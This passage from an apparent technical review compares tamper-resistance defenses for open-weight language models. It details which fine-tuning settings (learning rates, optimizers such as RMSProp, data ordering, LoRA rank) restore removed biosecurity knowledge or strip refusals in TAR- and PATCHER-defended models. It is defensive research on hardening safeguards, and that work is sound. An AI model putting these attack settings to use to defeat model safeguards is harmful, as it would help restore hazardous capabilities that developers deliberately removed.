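Wang and colleagues also tried using the forget set itself as $D$, which worked better than having no penalty but worse than using GSM8K. They attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the loss, since unlearning makes the model worse at the hazardous text while the penalty favors a model that has converged on that text. This conflict is specific to ILU. It doesn't arise in TAR, where the simulated attacker trains on hazardous text and the defender then penalizes the outcome. The finding is therefore no reason to leave hazardous text out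 of simulated attacks.

Simulating attackers that train only on harmless data gave partial protection against fine-tuning on hazardous data. After one pass through 60 examples from the forget set, the RMU model trained with the GSM8K penalty rose from 32% to 46% on WMDP, compared with a rise from 32% to 64% without the penalty. A competing method designed for this kind of attack, which trains the model to be insensitive to small changes in its weights, limited the rise to six points, from 34% to 40%.

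The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' comparison of ILU and TAR on Llama-3-8B. Both methods held average WMDP accuracy to 30% during harmless fine-tuning, and TAR took 63 times as long to train. But the six fine-tuning tasks contain no hazardous text, so the comparison leaves out the attacks that TAR mainly trains against.

One dataset was therefore enough for a fairly narrow purpose, protecting removed knowledge from fine-tuning on harmless tasks with definite answers. None of the six tasks resembles Alpaca, the kind of harmless data that hurt PATCHER most. For harmful data, PATCHER's poor results against Toxic-DPO suggest that one source will often not be enough.

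### Harmless first or harmful first

In TAR's biosecurity training, harmless-first attackers switch to biology data after a fraction of their steps drawn from a Beta(6, 3) distribution, which has a mean of two thirds. In a 64-step attack, the switch comes around step 43 on average, leaving about 21 steps of biology.

The early part of the attack is also useful because it gives the model practice against purely harmless fine-tuning, which none of the other biosecurity attackers does. In an average run, about ten of the 16 points at which TAR computes its loss come before the switch, when the attacker has trained only on harmless text.

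Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR with and without this kind of attacker to measure its effect. The figures are percent accuracy on the biosecurity questions after attack.

| Simulated attackers | All 26 test attackers | The two test attackers that combine harmless and biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Without the harmless-first attacker | 44.9 | 58.7 |
| With the harmless-first attacker | 35.2 | 29.7 |

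Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that a defender can patch a specific weakness, but their appendix complicates this reading. It describes the test version of the attack as the reverse of the training version, with biology text for the first 40% of the steps and harmless text for the remaining 60%. Yet they label both versions retain-then-forget. If the appendix is right, the model learned to resist an attack order not used in its training, which is more encouraging than a patch for one known attack. If the description is a slip, the result shows only that simulating an attack for 64 steps helps against a longer version of the same attack. A slip seems less likely, because they say explicitly that the two versions differ, but the shared label leaves some doubt.

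Either way, the addition helped against other attacks. Average accuracy after the 24 attacks that do not combine the two kinds of text still fell from about 44% to 36%, which accounts for most of the improvement in the overall average. A plausible reason is that the harmless steps move the weights away from their starting point before training on the biology text begins, so the model has to be robust over a wider region.

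Attacks on PATCHER's refusal safeguard were stronger when they started with harmless data. Each test attack trained for 1,600 steps on GSM8K math problems and 400 on harmful examples. The attack success rate was 30.8% with the math problems first and 21.9% with the harmful examples first. The other four defenses tested the same way, including plain safety training and TAR, also did worse when the harmful examples came last. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* attributes the difference to the harmless steps, which partly restore the model's safety when they come last.

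Hazardous knowledge may behave differently, because once an attacker has recovered some virology, training on unrelated text is unlikely to remove it. With a TAR model, a final stage of harmless data might even help the attacker by repairing general ability that the biology stage had damaged. That would fit Tamirisa and colleagues' report that the biology-first version was a potent attack on earlier models, although they did not test the explanation. The more dangerous order probably depends on the safeguard, so a defender who has enough compute should simulate both orders. Neither TAR nor PATCHER simulated an attacker that starts on harmful data and ends on harmless data.

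### Shuffling the examples

The order of the examples, which depends on the random seed, distorted the first published results for TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of TAR's own test attacks with new shuffling seeds and got very different outcomes. Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found that the data loader, the software that feeds examples to the model, ignored the user's seed and used a default. The test attacks had therefore presented examples only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used.

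The tests were therefore easier than they looked, because a test attack that repeats an order used in training probably starts along a path the defender has already trained against. The first release's reports of resistance to attacks of 1,000 steps or more were based on these tests.

After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times, with the training data in a different order each time. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run. The runs then began to differ, and by 1,000 steps the result depended on the data order. In the updated paper, they shortened the test attacks to 500 steps.

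The easiest way for a defender to vary the simulated attacks is to put the training data in a new order for each one, which adds almost no work or computation. Setting a different seed does not change the order if the software ignores the seed, but comparing the first few batches of two runs would reveal this. The defender then needs to test the finished model with data orders that the simulated attackers never used.

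## Learning rate, optimizer, schedule and batch size

The attacker's data largely determine the direction in which the weights move, while the learning rate, schedule and batch size mostly affect how far they move. The optimizer affects both. Papers often describe an attack by its learning rate, but a rate that produces a strong attack with one optimizer can be ineffective with another.

### How far one step goes

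The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). If $g_t$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss on the batch at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, SGD updates the weights by

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,g_t.$$

The larger a weight's gradient, the further the weight moves. Momentum, a common addition, carries over part of each earlier step. At its usual strength of 0.9, it can make steps up to ten times as long.

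Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are usually 0.9 and 0.999, $\epsilon$ is tiny, and the hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero. AdamW, the version that most attacks use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which makes almost no difference over a short attack.

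Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so the size cancels out. On the first step the result is almost exactly 1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$. Later steps are about as long for a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign, and shorter for a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign.

Attacks with the same learning rate aren't necessarily equally strong if they use different optimizers. Suppose a model has eight billion weights and the learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If Adam moves every weight by 0.00002, the total straight-line distance is 0.00002 × √(8 × 10⁹), or about 1.8. If the gradient has length 1, SGD moves the weights only 0.00002, about 90,000 times less. SGD would need a learning rate near 1.8 to move them as far, and adding momentum would shrink the gap by only a factor of ten.

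Multiplying Adam's learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far any one weight can travel. These are the ceilings for some of the attacks described so far, assuming a constant rate:

| Attack | Steps | Learning rate | Ceiling per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, simulated | 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0013 |
| TAR, simulated | 64 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0026 |
| TAR, test | 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
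| TAR, test | 500 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| PATCHER, simulated | 300 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 |
| PATCHER, usual test | 2,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |

The attack in the third row brought TAR's biosecurity model back to 60% accuracy, although it could move no weight farther than the simulated attackers could. How far an attack can move the weights therefore doesn't fully determine whether it succeeds. One possible explanation is that small steps can follow a narrow path to the old knowledge that larger steps overshoot. TAR's simulated attackers took only the larger steps.

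The optimizer also changes the direction in which an attack moves the weights. SGD mostly moves the weights with the largest gradients, whereas Adam moves all the weights by similar amounts. If the gradients were normally distributed, the first steps of the two optimizers would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The similarity is usually lower because a few weights usually have much larger gradients than the rest. A model trained only against Adam attacks has therefore been trained against somewhat different directions from those SGD would produce, even on the same data.

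### Attacks that barely attack

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tried five optimizer settings, all at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then must forget what it learned about some of them. Each attack made one pass through text about both the forgotten and the retained authors.

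They measured recovery by extraction strength, the share of a text that the model can complete word for word from the part before it. The last column below gives the general ability of a reference model, which was not trained on the forgotten authors, after the same attack. Its general ability score was 0.593 before any attack.

| Optimizer | Extraction strength, RMU | Extraction strength, NPO | Ability of the reference model |
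|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.593 |
| SGD | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.592 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.592 |
| Adagrad | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.583 |
| AdamW | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.446 |
| Adafactor | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.297 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that three of the five settings don't work as attacks, the two SGD settings because they change almost nothing and Adafactor because it ruins the model. AdamW does little better. It raises extraction strength by at most 0.099 here, and elsewhere in the paper they only consider attacks that raise it by at least 0.10 for at least one method.

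They also conclude that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate. This experiment can't really separate the two, because a rate of 10⁻⁴ is too low for SGD and too high for AdamW. Adagrad's success fits this explanation. It divides each gradient by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its steps shrink over time. If the gradients stay steady, $T$ steps of Adagrad move a weight by about $2\eta\sqrt{T}$. For runs of 100 to 400 steps at 10⁻⁴, this matches the distance AdamW would move it at a rate between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. AdamW at 2 × 10⁻⁵ gave an RMU model an extraction strength of 0.611, close to Adagrad's 0.597.

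Some of the attacks in TAR's tests may have been just as ineffective. The biosecurity model stayed near 25% accuracy under the two attacks that used momentum SGD, both with learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁵ or less. That would be evidence of resistance only if the same attacks could break a weaker safeguard.

At least one of the two optimizers, SGD or Adadelta, probably worked against RMU. An RMU model scored 31.2% before attack and averaged 64.9% after the 26 attacks. If the two SGD attacks had left its score unchanged, the other 24 would have averaged 67.7%, which is plausible for a model that scores 70.5% without any safeguard. If the two Adadelta attacks had also failed, the remaining 22 would have averaged 71.0%, slightly above the undefended model's score. Adadelta is more likely to have worked, since it also raised TAR's score to 43% and 44%.

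The SGD results should therefore count for very little. Excluding them raises TAR's average only from 35.2% to 36.1%, but a defender who simulated such attacks would waste training rounds on attacks that barely change the weights.

### The useful band of learning rates

When Chen and colleagues kept AdamW and varied only the learning rate, they found a narrow useful range. The table also includes their own method, FRP, which zeroes the weights that matter most for the forgotten text and least for the retained text.

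| Learning rate | Extraction strength, RMU | Extraction strength, NPO | Extraction strength, FRP | Ability of the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.593 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.590 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.588 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.582 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 | 0.541 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.446 |

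At the lower end of the band, a modest increase in the learning rate can make an attack much more effective. For RMU, doubling the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ turned a harmless attack into one that recovered much of the forgotten text. The best rate also depends on the safeguard. Attacks recovered the most from RMU at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the most from NPO and FRP at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A defender who tested all three at 10⁻⁴ would conclude that they were about equally robust.

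A defender gains little by simulating attacks outside the band. Attacks below it barely change the weights, so the tamper-resistance loss mostly repeats ordinary safety training. Attacks above it damage the model so badly that no attacker would want it, and gradients computed on that model may well make training less stable.

The band also depends on the model and the attack. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of 113 million to about one billion weights from scratch on text with most of the medical content removed. In some of these models, they also suppressed medical knowledge at regular intervals during training. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and searched for the learning rate that restored medical ability fastest. For models trained with AdamW, it was 5 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, at least ten times the best rates in the table above. In every case, the next lower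 and next higher rates they tried were slower or never reached the goal.

The safeguard changed the best learning rate here too. For AdamW-trained models of both sizes that Glarou and Jaggi tested, the fastest attack used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the filtered model and 10⁻³ on the model with suppression. Reusing the filtered model's best rate against the model with suppression would have made suppression look somewhat stronger than it was.

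The highest learning rate at which an attack works can also depend on the attacker's loss. PATCHER tested an attack that trains a model to make its own refusals less likely, instead of training it on harmful answers. This attack wrecked the model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so PATCHER halved the rate and decayed it to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers still works well at ten times the halved rate.

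Fine-tuning a TAR-defended model for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ restored most of its biosecurity knowledge. That rate looks far too low to matter in the table above, but those tests used different models, data and numbers of steps. A defender who chose the range of learning rates by attacking an undefended model for a few steps might set the lower limit too high and exclude the attackers that later succeed.

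### One training setting, many test settings

PATCHER shows how well training against one group of settings carries over to others. All of its simulated attacks used AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 4, the same settings as its usual test. The theory behind the method also assumes that the real and simulated attackers use the same learning rate.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* then varies these settings one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the three benchmarks. The last column shows how much lower PATCHER's ASR is than that of a model with plain safety training.

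| Test setting | PATCHER | Plain safety training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 20.9 | 51.1 | 59% |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 44.7 | 57.3 | 22% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64.4 | 79.9 | 19% |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 59.1 | 70.2 | 16% |
| Batch size 8 | 31.3 | 37.4 | 16% |
| Batch size 16 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 38% |
| RMSProp optimizer | 44.9 | 55.7 | 19% |
| Muon optimizer | 4.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
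| Cosine schedule | 28.0 | 39.8 | 30% |
| Warmup, then constant rate | 23.9 | 38.9 | 39% |

All nine changes reduced PATCHER's relative advantage. The results for the changed settings have no reported spread, so the smaller differences could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all nine reductions.

Changing the learning rate did the most damage. Doubling it more than doubled PATCHER's ASR, while the plainly trained model's rose by only six points. Most of the attacker's gain therefore came from moving outside the conditions PATCHER was trained against, and only a little from the attack being stronger in general. For both models, the ASR peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell at 10⁻⁴, which is consistent with only a limited range of learning rates being useful to an attacker. The PATCHER paper acknowledges that a moderately higher rate threatens the method.

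RMSProp gave a similar result. Like Adam, it divides each gradient by its recent typical size, but its basic form doesn't average the gradients themselves. It attacked the plainly trained model only slightly better than AdamW did, yet it more than doubled PATCHER's ASR. One possible reason is that common versions of RMSProp lack Adam's correction for averages that start at zero, which can make the first step about ten times as long as Adam's at the same learning rate. A first step that large could take the model away from the paths PATCHER had trained against, although nobody has tested this.

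The Muon result, by contrast, is almost no evidence of PATCHER's strength, because the same attack achieved only 7.1% on the plainly trained model. Muon updates whole weight matrices, making each update equally strong in every independent direction of the matrix. In its basic form, it moves a typical weight in a square matrix of width $n$ by about $\eta/\sqrt{n}$, which for a width of 1,500 is 39 times less than Adam at the same learning rate. Glarou and Jaggi rescale each Muon update to match the typical size of an AdamW update. If PATCHER's test did not do this, the attack was probably far too weak.

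Batch size is harder to interpret. PATCHER's ASR rose and then fell as the batch grew, while the plainly trained model's ASR fell steadily. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which should help an attacker who takes the same number of steps. But if the attacker makes the same number of passes through the data, quadrupling the batch cuts the number of steps to a quarter, and Adam can then move each weight only a quarter as far. A defender who varies the batch size in simulated attacks should keep the number of steps constant, or the attack length will change too. In TAR's tests, halving or doubling the batch left accuracy between 24% and 28%.

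The schedule mattered little for PATCHER. A cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero halves the total distance an attack can move the weights, and PATCHER's ASR still rose by seven points. TAR was more sensitive to the schedule. An attack whose learning rate repeatedly decayed and restarted defeated its biosecurity model, which reached 52% or 53% accuracy. Such a schedule spends part of the attack at very low rates, which TAR already resisted poorly, so adding low-rate attackers to training might fix both weaknesses.

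### Whether an attacker needs another optimizer

Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from using optimizers other than AdamW to attack an undefended model. They ran three searches of 70 trials each for the best low-rank attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With AdamW alone and 64 harmful examples, the best attacks scored about 0.63 on StrongREJECT. When the search could also choose SGD or Adafactor, the best attacks still used AdamW and were no stronger. Increasing the data to 3,000 examples raised the best scores to about 0.7.

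This result is weaker evidence about SGD than about Adafactor. Hossain and colleagues search learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ in their main tests. If they kept that range for the optimizer comparison, the rates were probably all too low for SGD to be competitive. Adafactor takes steps of roughly Adam's size in its usual fine-tuning setup, so that range would suit it better.

The finding is also compatible with PATCHER's trouble with RMSProp. On PATCHER's plainly trained model, RMSProp was only about five points better than AdamW, so an attacker has little reason to look beyond AdamW when a model has no special defense. The optimizer mattered much more once the model had been trained against AdamW alone, so an attacker may gain a lot by switching when the defender has simulated only AdamW.

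The optimizer used to train the original model may matter too. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning is weaker when its optimizer differs from the one used in pretraining. They add that AdamW attacks were slower against their own Muon-trained models, though they give no figures. They therefore always attacked a model with the optimizer that had trained it. Their best peak learning rate for Muon was usually 2 × 10⁻³, two to four times the best rates for AdamW, even after rescaling. The best warmup was three steps for AdamW and none for Muon.

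Such a mismatch might have contributed to Muon's poor performance against PATCHER's models, in addition to the size of its steps. It gives defenders a reason to prioritize the optimizer that trained the model, but not to leave out the others, since RMSProp worked well against PATCHER.

### Drawing the settings

These results suggest choosing rates separately for each optimizer. A defender could do this as follows.

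1. Take a model with an ordinary safeguard and attack it at rates a factor of two apart, from well below to well above the expected best rate.
2. Keep the rates that remove the safeguard without costing the model too much general ability.
3. During training, draw rates from that band on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is equally likely.
4. Repeat the search on the partly trained model, and extend the band if other rates have started to work.

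Drawing learning rates on a logarithmic scale makes a large difference when the range is wide. Suppose the useful band runs from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the defender draws rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. With a uniform draw, 95% of the attacks would use a rate above the band and only 4% would fall inside it. With a logarithmic draw, 23% would fall inside. Hossain and colleagues use a logarithmic draw for their test attacks. Narrowing the range first helps even more, because a defender can tolerate far fewer wasted attacks than a tester can.

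There is good evidence that attacks work only within a band of learning rates, as several experiments found that they fail at very low and very high rates. The evidence that resistance at one rate carries over poorly to others is also fairly strong, since both TAR and PATCHER had this weakness. It is still an inference that sampling a wider range of rates during training would fix it. PATCHER recommends adding simulated attackers with other rates and optimizers but does not train such a version.

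Training against several learning rates, including the attacker's, isn't enough if the rest of the training fails. For comparison with PATCHER, the same developers trained a refusal version of TAR with its three original learning rates. When they attacked it at 2 × 10⁻⁵, one of those rates, its ASR was 89.4%, compared with 57.3% for plain safety training. This doesn't show that the extra rates did any harm, because TAR and PATCHER also differ in their losses, attack lengths and number of updates.

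When compute is limited, the learning rate is probably the first setting to vary, because changing it weakened PATCHER's defense most and a simulated attack takes the same compute at any rate. Higher rates also let a short attack move the weights farther. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, PATCHER's 300-step attacks could have moved each weight by up to 0.015 instead of 0.003, close to the maximum of 0.02 in its 2,000-step test. It is unclear whether a short attack at a high rate is a good substitute for a long one at a low rate, and TAR's results with small steps suggest including some attacks that use them.

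RMSProp is a good second optimizer to use alongside AdamW, since it did well against PATCHER. SGD is worth including only at a learning rate high enough to break an ordinary safeguard. With almost no extra work, the defender can record how far the weights moved and how much the attacker's loss fell in each simulated attack. If both are small in the first rounds of training, the attacker's settings are probably the cause, since the model has had little time to become resistant.

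## Full-parameter, low-rank and generated weight changes

The defender also has to decide which weights the simulated attacker may change. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight independently, while low-rank (LoRA) fine-tuning allows only certain patterns of change. Some defenses train against weight changes that a second network generates, or against small disturbances of a fixed size, without running a fine-tuning attack.

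### How a low-rank update works

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that scales the update. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, the attacker trains 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. But every row of the update has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows of $A$. LoRA suits attackers with modest hardware because Adam stores two running averages for every number it trains, so training fewer numbers takes less memory.

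Training normally starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the first step differs from a full-parameter step in both direction and size. With plain gradient descent, the first LoRA step is the full-parameter step restricted to the 16 random directions in $A$. The cosine similarity between the two steps is about √(16/4096), or 0.06.

The difference in size matters for choosing learning rates. Adam's first step moves each entry of $B$ by the learning rate, but the weights change by $B$ times $A$, and the entries of $A$ usually start at around 0.009 for a matrix this wide. With $\alpha=32$, a typical weight moves by 2 × √16 × 0.009, or about 0.07 times the learning rate, which is about one-fourteenth as far as in a full-parameter attack with the same learning rate. Later steps are larger because $B$ has grown and $A$ has started to change.

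### Why full-parameter attackers may not cover low-rank ones

Training a model against full-parameter attackers does not guarantee that it will resist LoRA attackers, even though full-parameter fine-tuning could produce any weight change that LoRA can. It would if training covered every set of weights that a full-parameter attacker could reach. But the tamper-resistance loss is an average over the attacks that the defender runs, so it depends only on the weights those attacks pass through, and TAR's 750 simulated attacks miss almost all of the reachable weights. A full-parameter attack will practically never produce a change of rank 16, because all 4,096 rows of the change would have to lie in the same 16-dimensional subspace.

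A model that withstands full-parameter attacks over a wide region of weight space may well also withstand some LoRA attacks that pass near that region. Both kinds of attacker can reduce the same loss on the same data, and LoRA is popular because a low-rank change can often achieve most of what a full-parameter change can.

### LoRA attacks on models trained against full-parameter attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues simulated only full-parameter attackers when they trained TAR. Their LoRA test attacks changed all seven large matrices in each layer, at rank 16 with $\alpha=32$. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after these attacks and after two full-parameter attacks.

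| Test attack on TAR | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 68 | 38 | 36 |
| LoRA, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 32 | 34 |
| Full-parameter, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| Full-parameter, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 27 | 25 |
| No safeguard | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |

Some resistance carried over in chemistry and cybersecurity, where TAR still removed between 43% and 69% of the model's score above random guessing. In biosecurity, it removed only 5% at the lower learning rate and 19% at the higher one.

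The biosecurity model may be weak to LoRA partly because it is weak to small steps. By the calculation above, the two LoRA attacks start with steps about as large as those of full-parameter attacks at learning rates of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the full-parameter attack at 2 × 10⁻⁶ reached 60%. The lower LoRA learning rate was also more effective in all three subjects. But small steps can't be the whole explanation, because in chemistry and cybersecurity the full-parameter attack with small steps stayed close to guessing, while the LoRA attacks did clearly better. Adding a full-parameter attacker with a low learning rate to the training list might therefore fix part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

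PATCHER, which also simulates only full-parameter attacks, had similarly mixed results. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the three benchmarks, for PATCHER, plain safety training, and two other defenses, Booster and Vaccine.

| Test attack | PATCHER | Plain safety training | Booster | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20.9 | 51.1 | 54.9 | 64.3 |
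| LoRA rank 32, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 16.5 |
| LoRA rank 128, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.3 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 51.0 |
| Full-parameter, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64.4 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 68.3 |
| LoRA rank 32, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 61.0 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 78.7 |
| LoRA rank 128, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 63.3 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 80.9 |

The weakest LoRA attack achieved only 1.3% on the plainly trained model because its learning rate was too low for LoRA. Its 0.7% against PATCHER is therefore as uninformative as the result for Muon.

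At 5 × 10⁻⁵ the LoRA attacks do work, and PATCHER reduces the ASR by only 10% at rank 32 and 14% at rank 128. Part of this weakness comes from the learning rate, which is five times the one PATCHER trained against. Comparing attacks that do similar damage to the plainly trained model helps separate the effect of the learning rate from that of LoRA. The rank-32 attack raised that model's ASR to 67.5%, between the full-parameter attacks at 2 × 10⁻⁵ (57.3%) and 5 × 10⁻⁵ (79.9%). PATCHER reduced the ASR by 22% and 19% against those two attacks, so switching to LoRA seems to have roughly halved its remaining advantage. The gaps are small and the results have no reported spread, so this is only a rough estimate.

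*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* suggests raising the learning rate of the simulated attacks. That seems sensible, but the comparison above suggests that a higher rate alone would not fully close the gap.

### Defenses designed with LoRA in mind

According to the PATCHER paper, most earlier defenses of this type, including Vaccine and Booster, were designed mainly for LoRA and similar methods that restrict the weight change. Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing despite disturbances to its activations, the intermediate numbers each layer computes. Booster simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning. Under the usual full-parameter attack, both did worse than plain safety training.

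Neither Vaccine nor Booster had much resistance to LoRA attacks, which seems a simpler explanation for this result than LoRA resistance failing to carry over to full-parameter attacks. Vaccine also did worse than plain safety training against all four LoRA attacks, and Booster stayed within five points of plain training in all six rows of the table. Bad tuning is a possible cause, although PATCHER's developers tried eight disturbance sizes for Vaccine, from 0.1 to 200, and used the best.

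Zloczower and colleagues found the same weakness with longer LoRA attacks. In 72 LoRA attacks, each making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, every defended model became more harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models, including Vaccine and Booster, ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's StrongREJECT score. Earlier tests may have made such defenses look better than they are because the attacks were short. The field still lacks a defense that clearly resists long LoRA attacks and has also been tested against full-parameter ones.

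### The effect on honest users of LoRA

Many people use LoRA to adapt open models for legitimate purposes, so training that blocks low-rank attacks could also hinder them. PATCHER's accuracy on GSM8K after the LoRA attacks gives some idea of whether a user could still teach the model something useful, because the attack data normally include GSM8K's mathematics problems as well as harmful examples. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy was 16.6% at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 128, compared with 29.6% after full-parameter fine-tuning.

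The paper suggests that a model trained to be insensitive to constrained weight changes may not learn enough from low-rank updates. The evidence for this is weak for PATCHER, because the plainly trained model scored only 16.0% at both ranks and PATCHER beat it in all four LoRA tests. Most of the fall probably comes from fine-tuning with LoRA at these settings, whatever the defense. Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ improved PATCHER's scores slightly, to 19.1% and 23.0%, while the plainly trained model's fell to 9.0% and 10.4%.

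Booster fits the explanation better, because it scored between 2.4% and 8.0%, below plain training every time. Vaccine had the highest accuracy in all four tests and the highest ASR. Perhaps a model that is easy to teach mathematics with LoRA is also easy to teach harmful answers, but three defenses are too few to establish a trade-off.

### A network that generates the attack

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, replace the simulated fine-tuning with a second network that learns to produce harmful LoRA updates directly. A network whose output is the weights of another network is called a hypernetwork. One round works like this:

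1. Run a harmful request through the defended model and record the activations at the chosen layers.
2. Feed these activations to the hypernetwork, which returns two thin matrices for each layer.
3. Add the product of each pair to that layer's weights. The result is the attacked model.
4. On the attacker's turn, update the hypernetwork so that the attacked model prefers the harmful answer to the safe one. On the defender's turn, freeze the hypernetwork and update the defended model so that the attacked model prefers the safe answer.

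The two sides take turns for equal numbers of steps. The defender's tamper-resistance loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TR}}=-\log\sigma\big(\log p(y_{\mathrm{safe}}\mid x)-\log p(y_{\mathrm{harm}}\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the request, $p$ is the probability that the attacked model gives to an answer, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The attacker minimizes the same expression with the two answers swapped. The defender protects general ability separately, with a loss on the unattacked model. The defender's own changes are also low-rank, at rank 16.

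According to Sanyal and colleagues, generating an attack is orders of magnitude faster than even one step of fine-tuning, and TAR runs 64 steps for every update. Gradients can also pass through the hypernetwork, so the defender doesn't have to treat the attack vector as a constant. The total saving is smaller than this speedup because the defender also has to train the hypernetwork, and in each round the large model still has to compute the activations and then run with the generated update. On a model with 12 billion weights, AntiDote was nearly as fast as Booster and used 73.6 GB of memory, compared with Booster's 82.5 GB.

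Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion weights, fine-tuning each on data in which one example in five was harmful. A classifier then judged 5.1% to 9.8% of the models' answers unsafe, depending on the model. The average across the ten models was 7.4% with AntiDote, compared with 9.6% for Booster, 29.0% for TAR, 32.2% for Vaccine and 38.6% for plain safety training. On nine of the ten models, accuracy on useful tasks was at least as high with AntiDote as with plain safety training.

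These good results don't show that the hypernetwork is responsible for the improvement. Booster, with its single simulated step, achieved over 90% of the improvement and did slightly better than AntiDote on one of the ten models. In a separate test on GSM8K, Booster's harmful score was 6.5% and AntiDote's was 8.8%. Booster failed in PATCHER's tests, which suggests that the fine-tuning attack here was much easier to resist. The conference version of the paper doesn't specify whether the attack changed all the weights or used LoRA, or how many steps it ran. Neither PATCHER's developers nor Zloczower and colleagues tested AntiDote, so a comparison under a long attack is still missing.

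### What a generator can and cannot represent

The hypernetwork's main advantage is that it takes the current model's activations as input and keeps training as the defender improves, so the defender can't learn to resist only a fixed list of attackers. The hypernetwork can also produce weight changes that no short fine-tuning run would reach.

The generator also produces only low-rank changes, and only in the layers that the defender has chosen. If a full-parameter attack spread its change evenly over all the directions of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-16 update could reproduce only 0.4% of the change's squared length. Real changes are more concentrated, but the generator still can't represent the part that a low-rank update leaves out.

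The generated attacks also differ from fine-tuning. The hypernetwork makes a new update for each request, whereas a real attacker needs one set of weights that works for many requests. A generated update has no learning rate, optimizer or number of steps, so the defender can't vary the attacks by changing those settings. The attacker's loss also has no term that keeps the attacked model useful, so the hypernetwork may produce updates that no attacker would want because they ruin the model.

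The hypernetwork's attacks may also lack variety, because its loss rewards effective attacks but not different ones. It could keep producing one kind of weight change until the defender has blocked it. Sanyal and colleagues report a related weakness in their tests with cleverly worded prompts. AntiDote did slightly worse than Booster and TAR when the prompt hid a harmful request among harmless instructions, which they attribute to the hypernetwork receiving activations that looked normal.

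### Small disturbances instead of attacks

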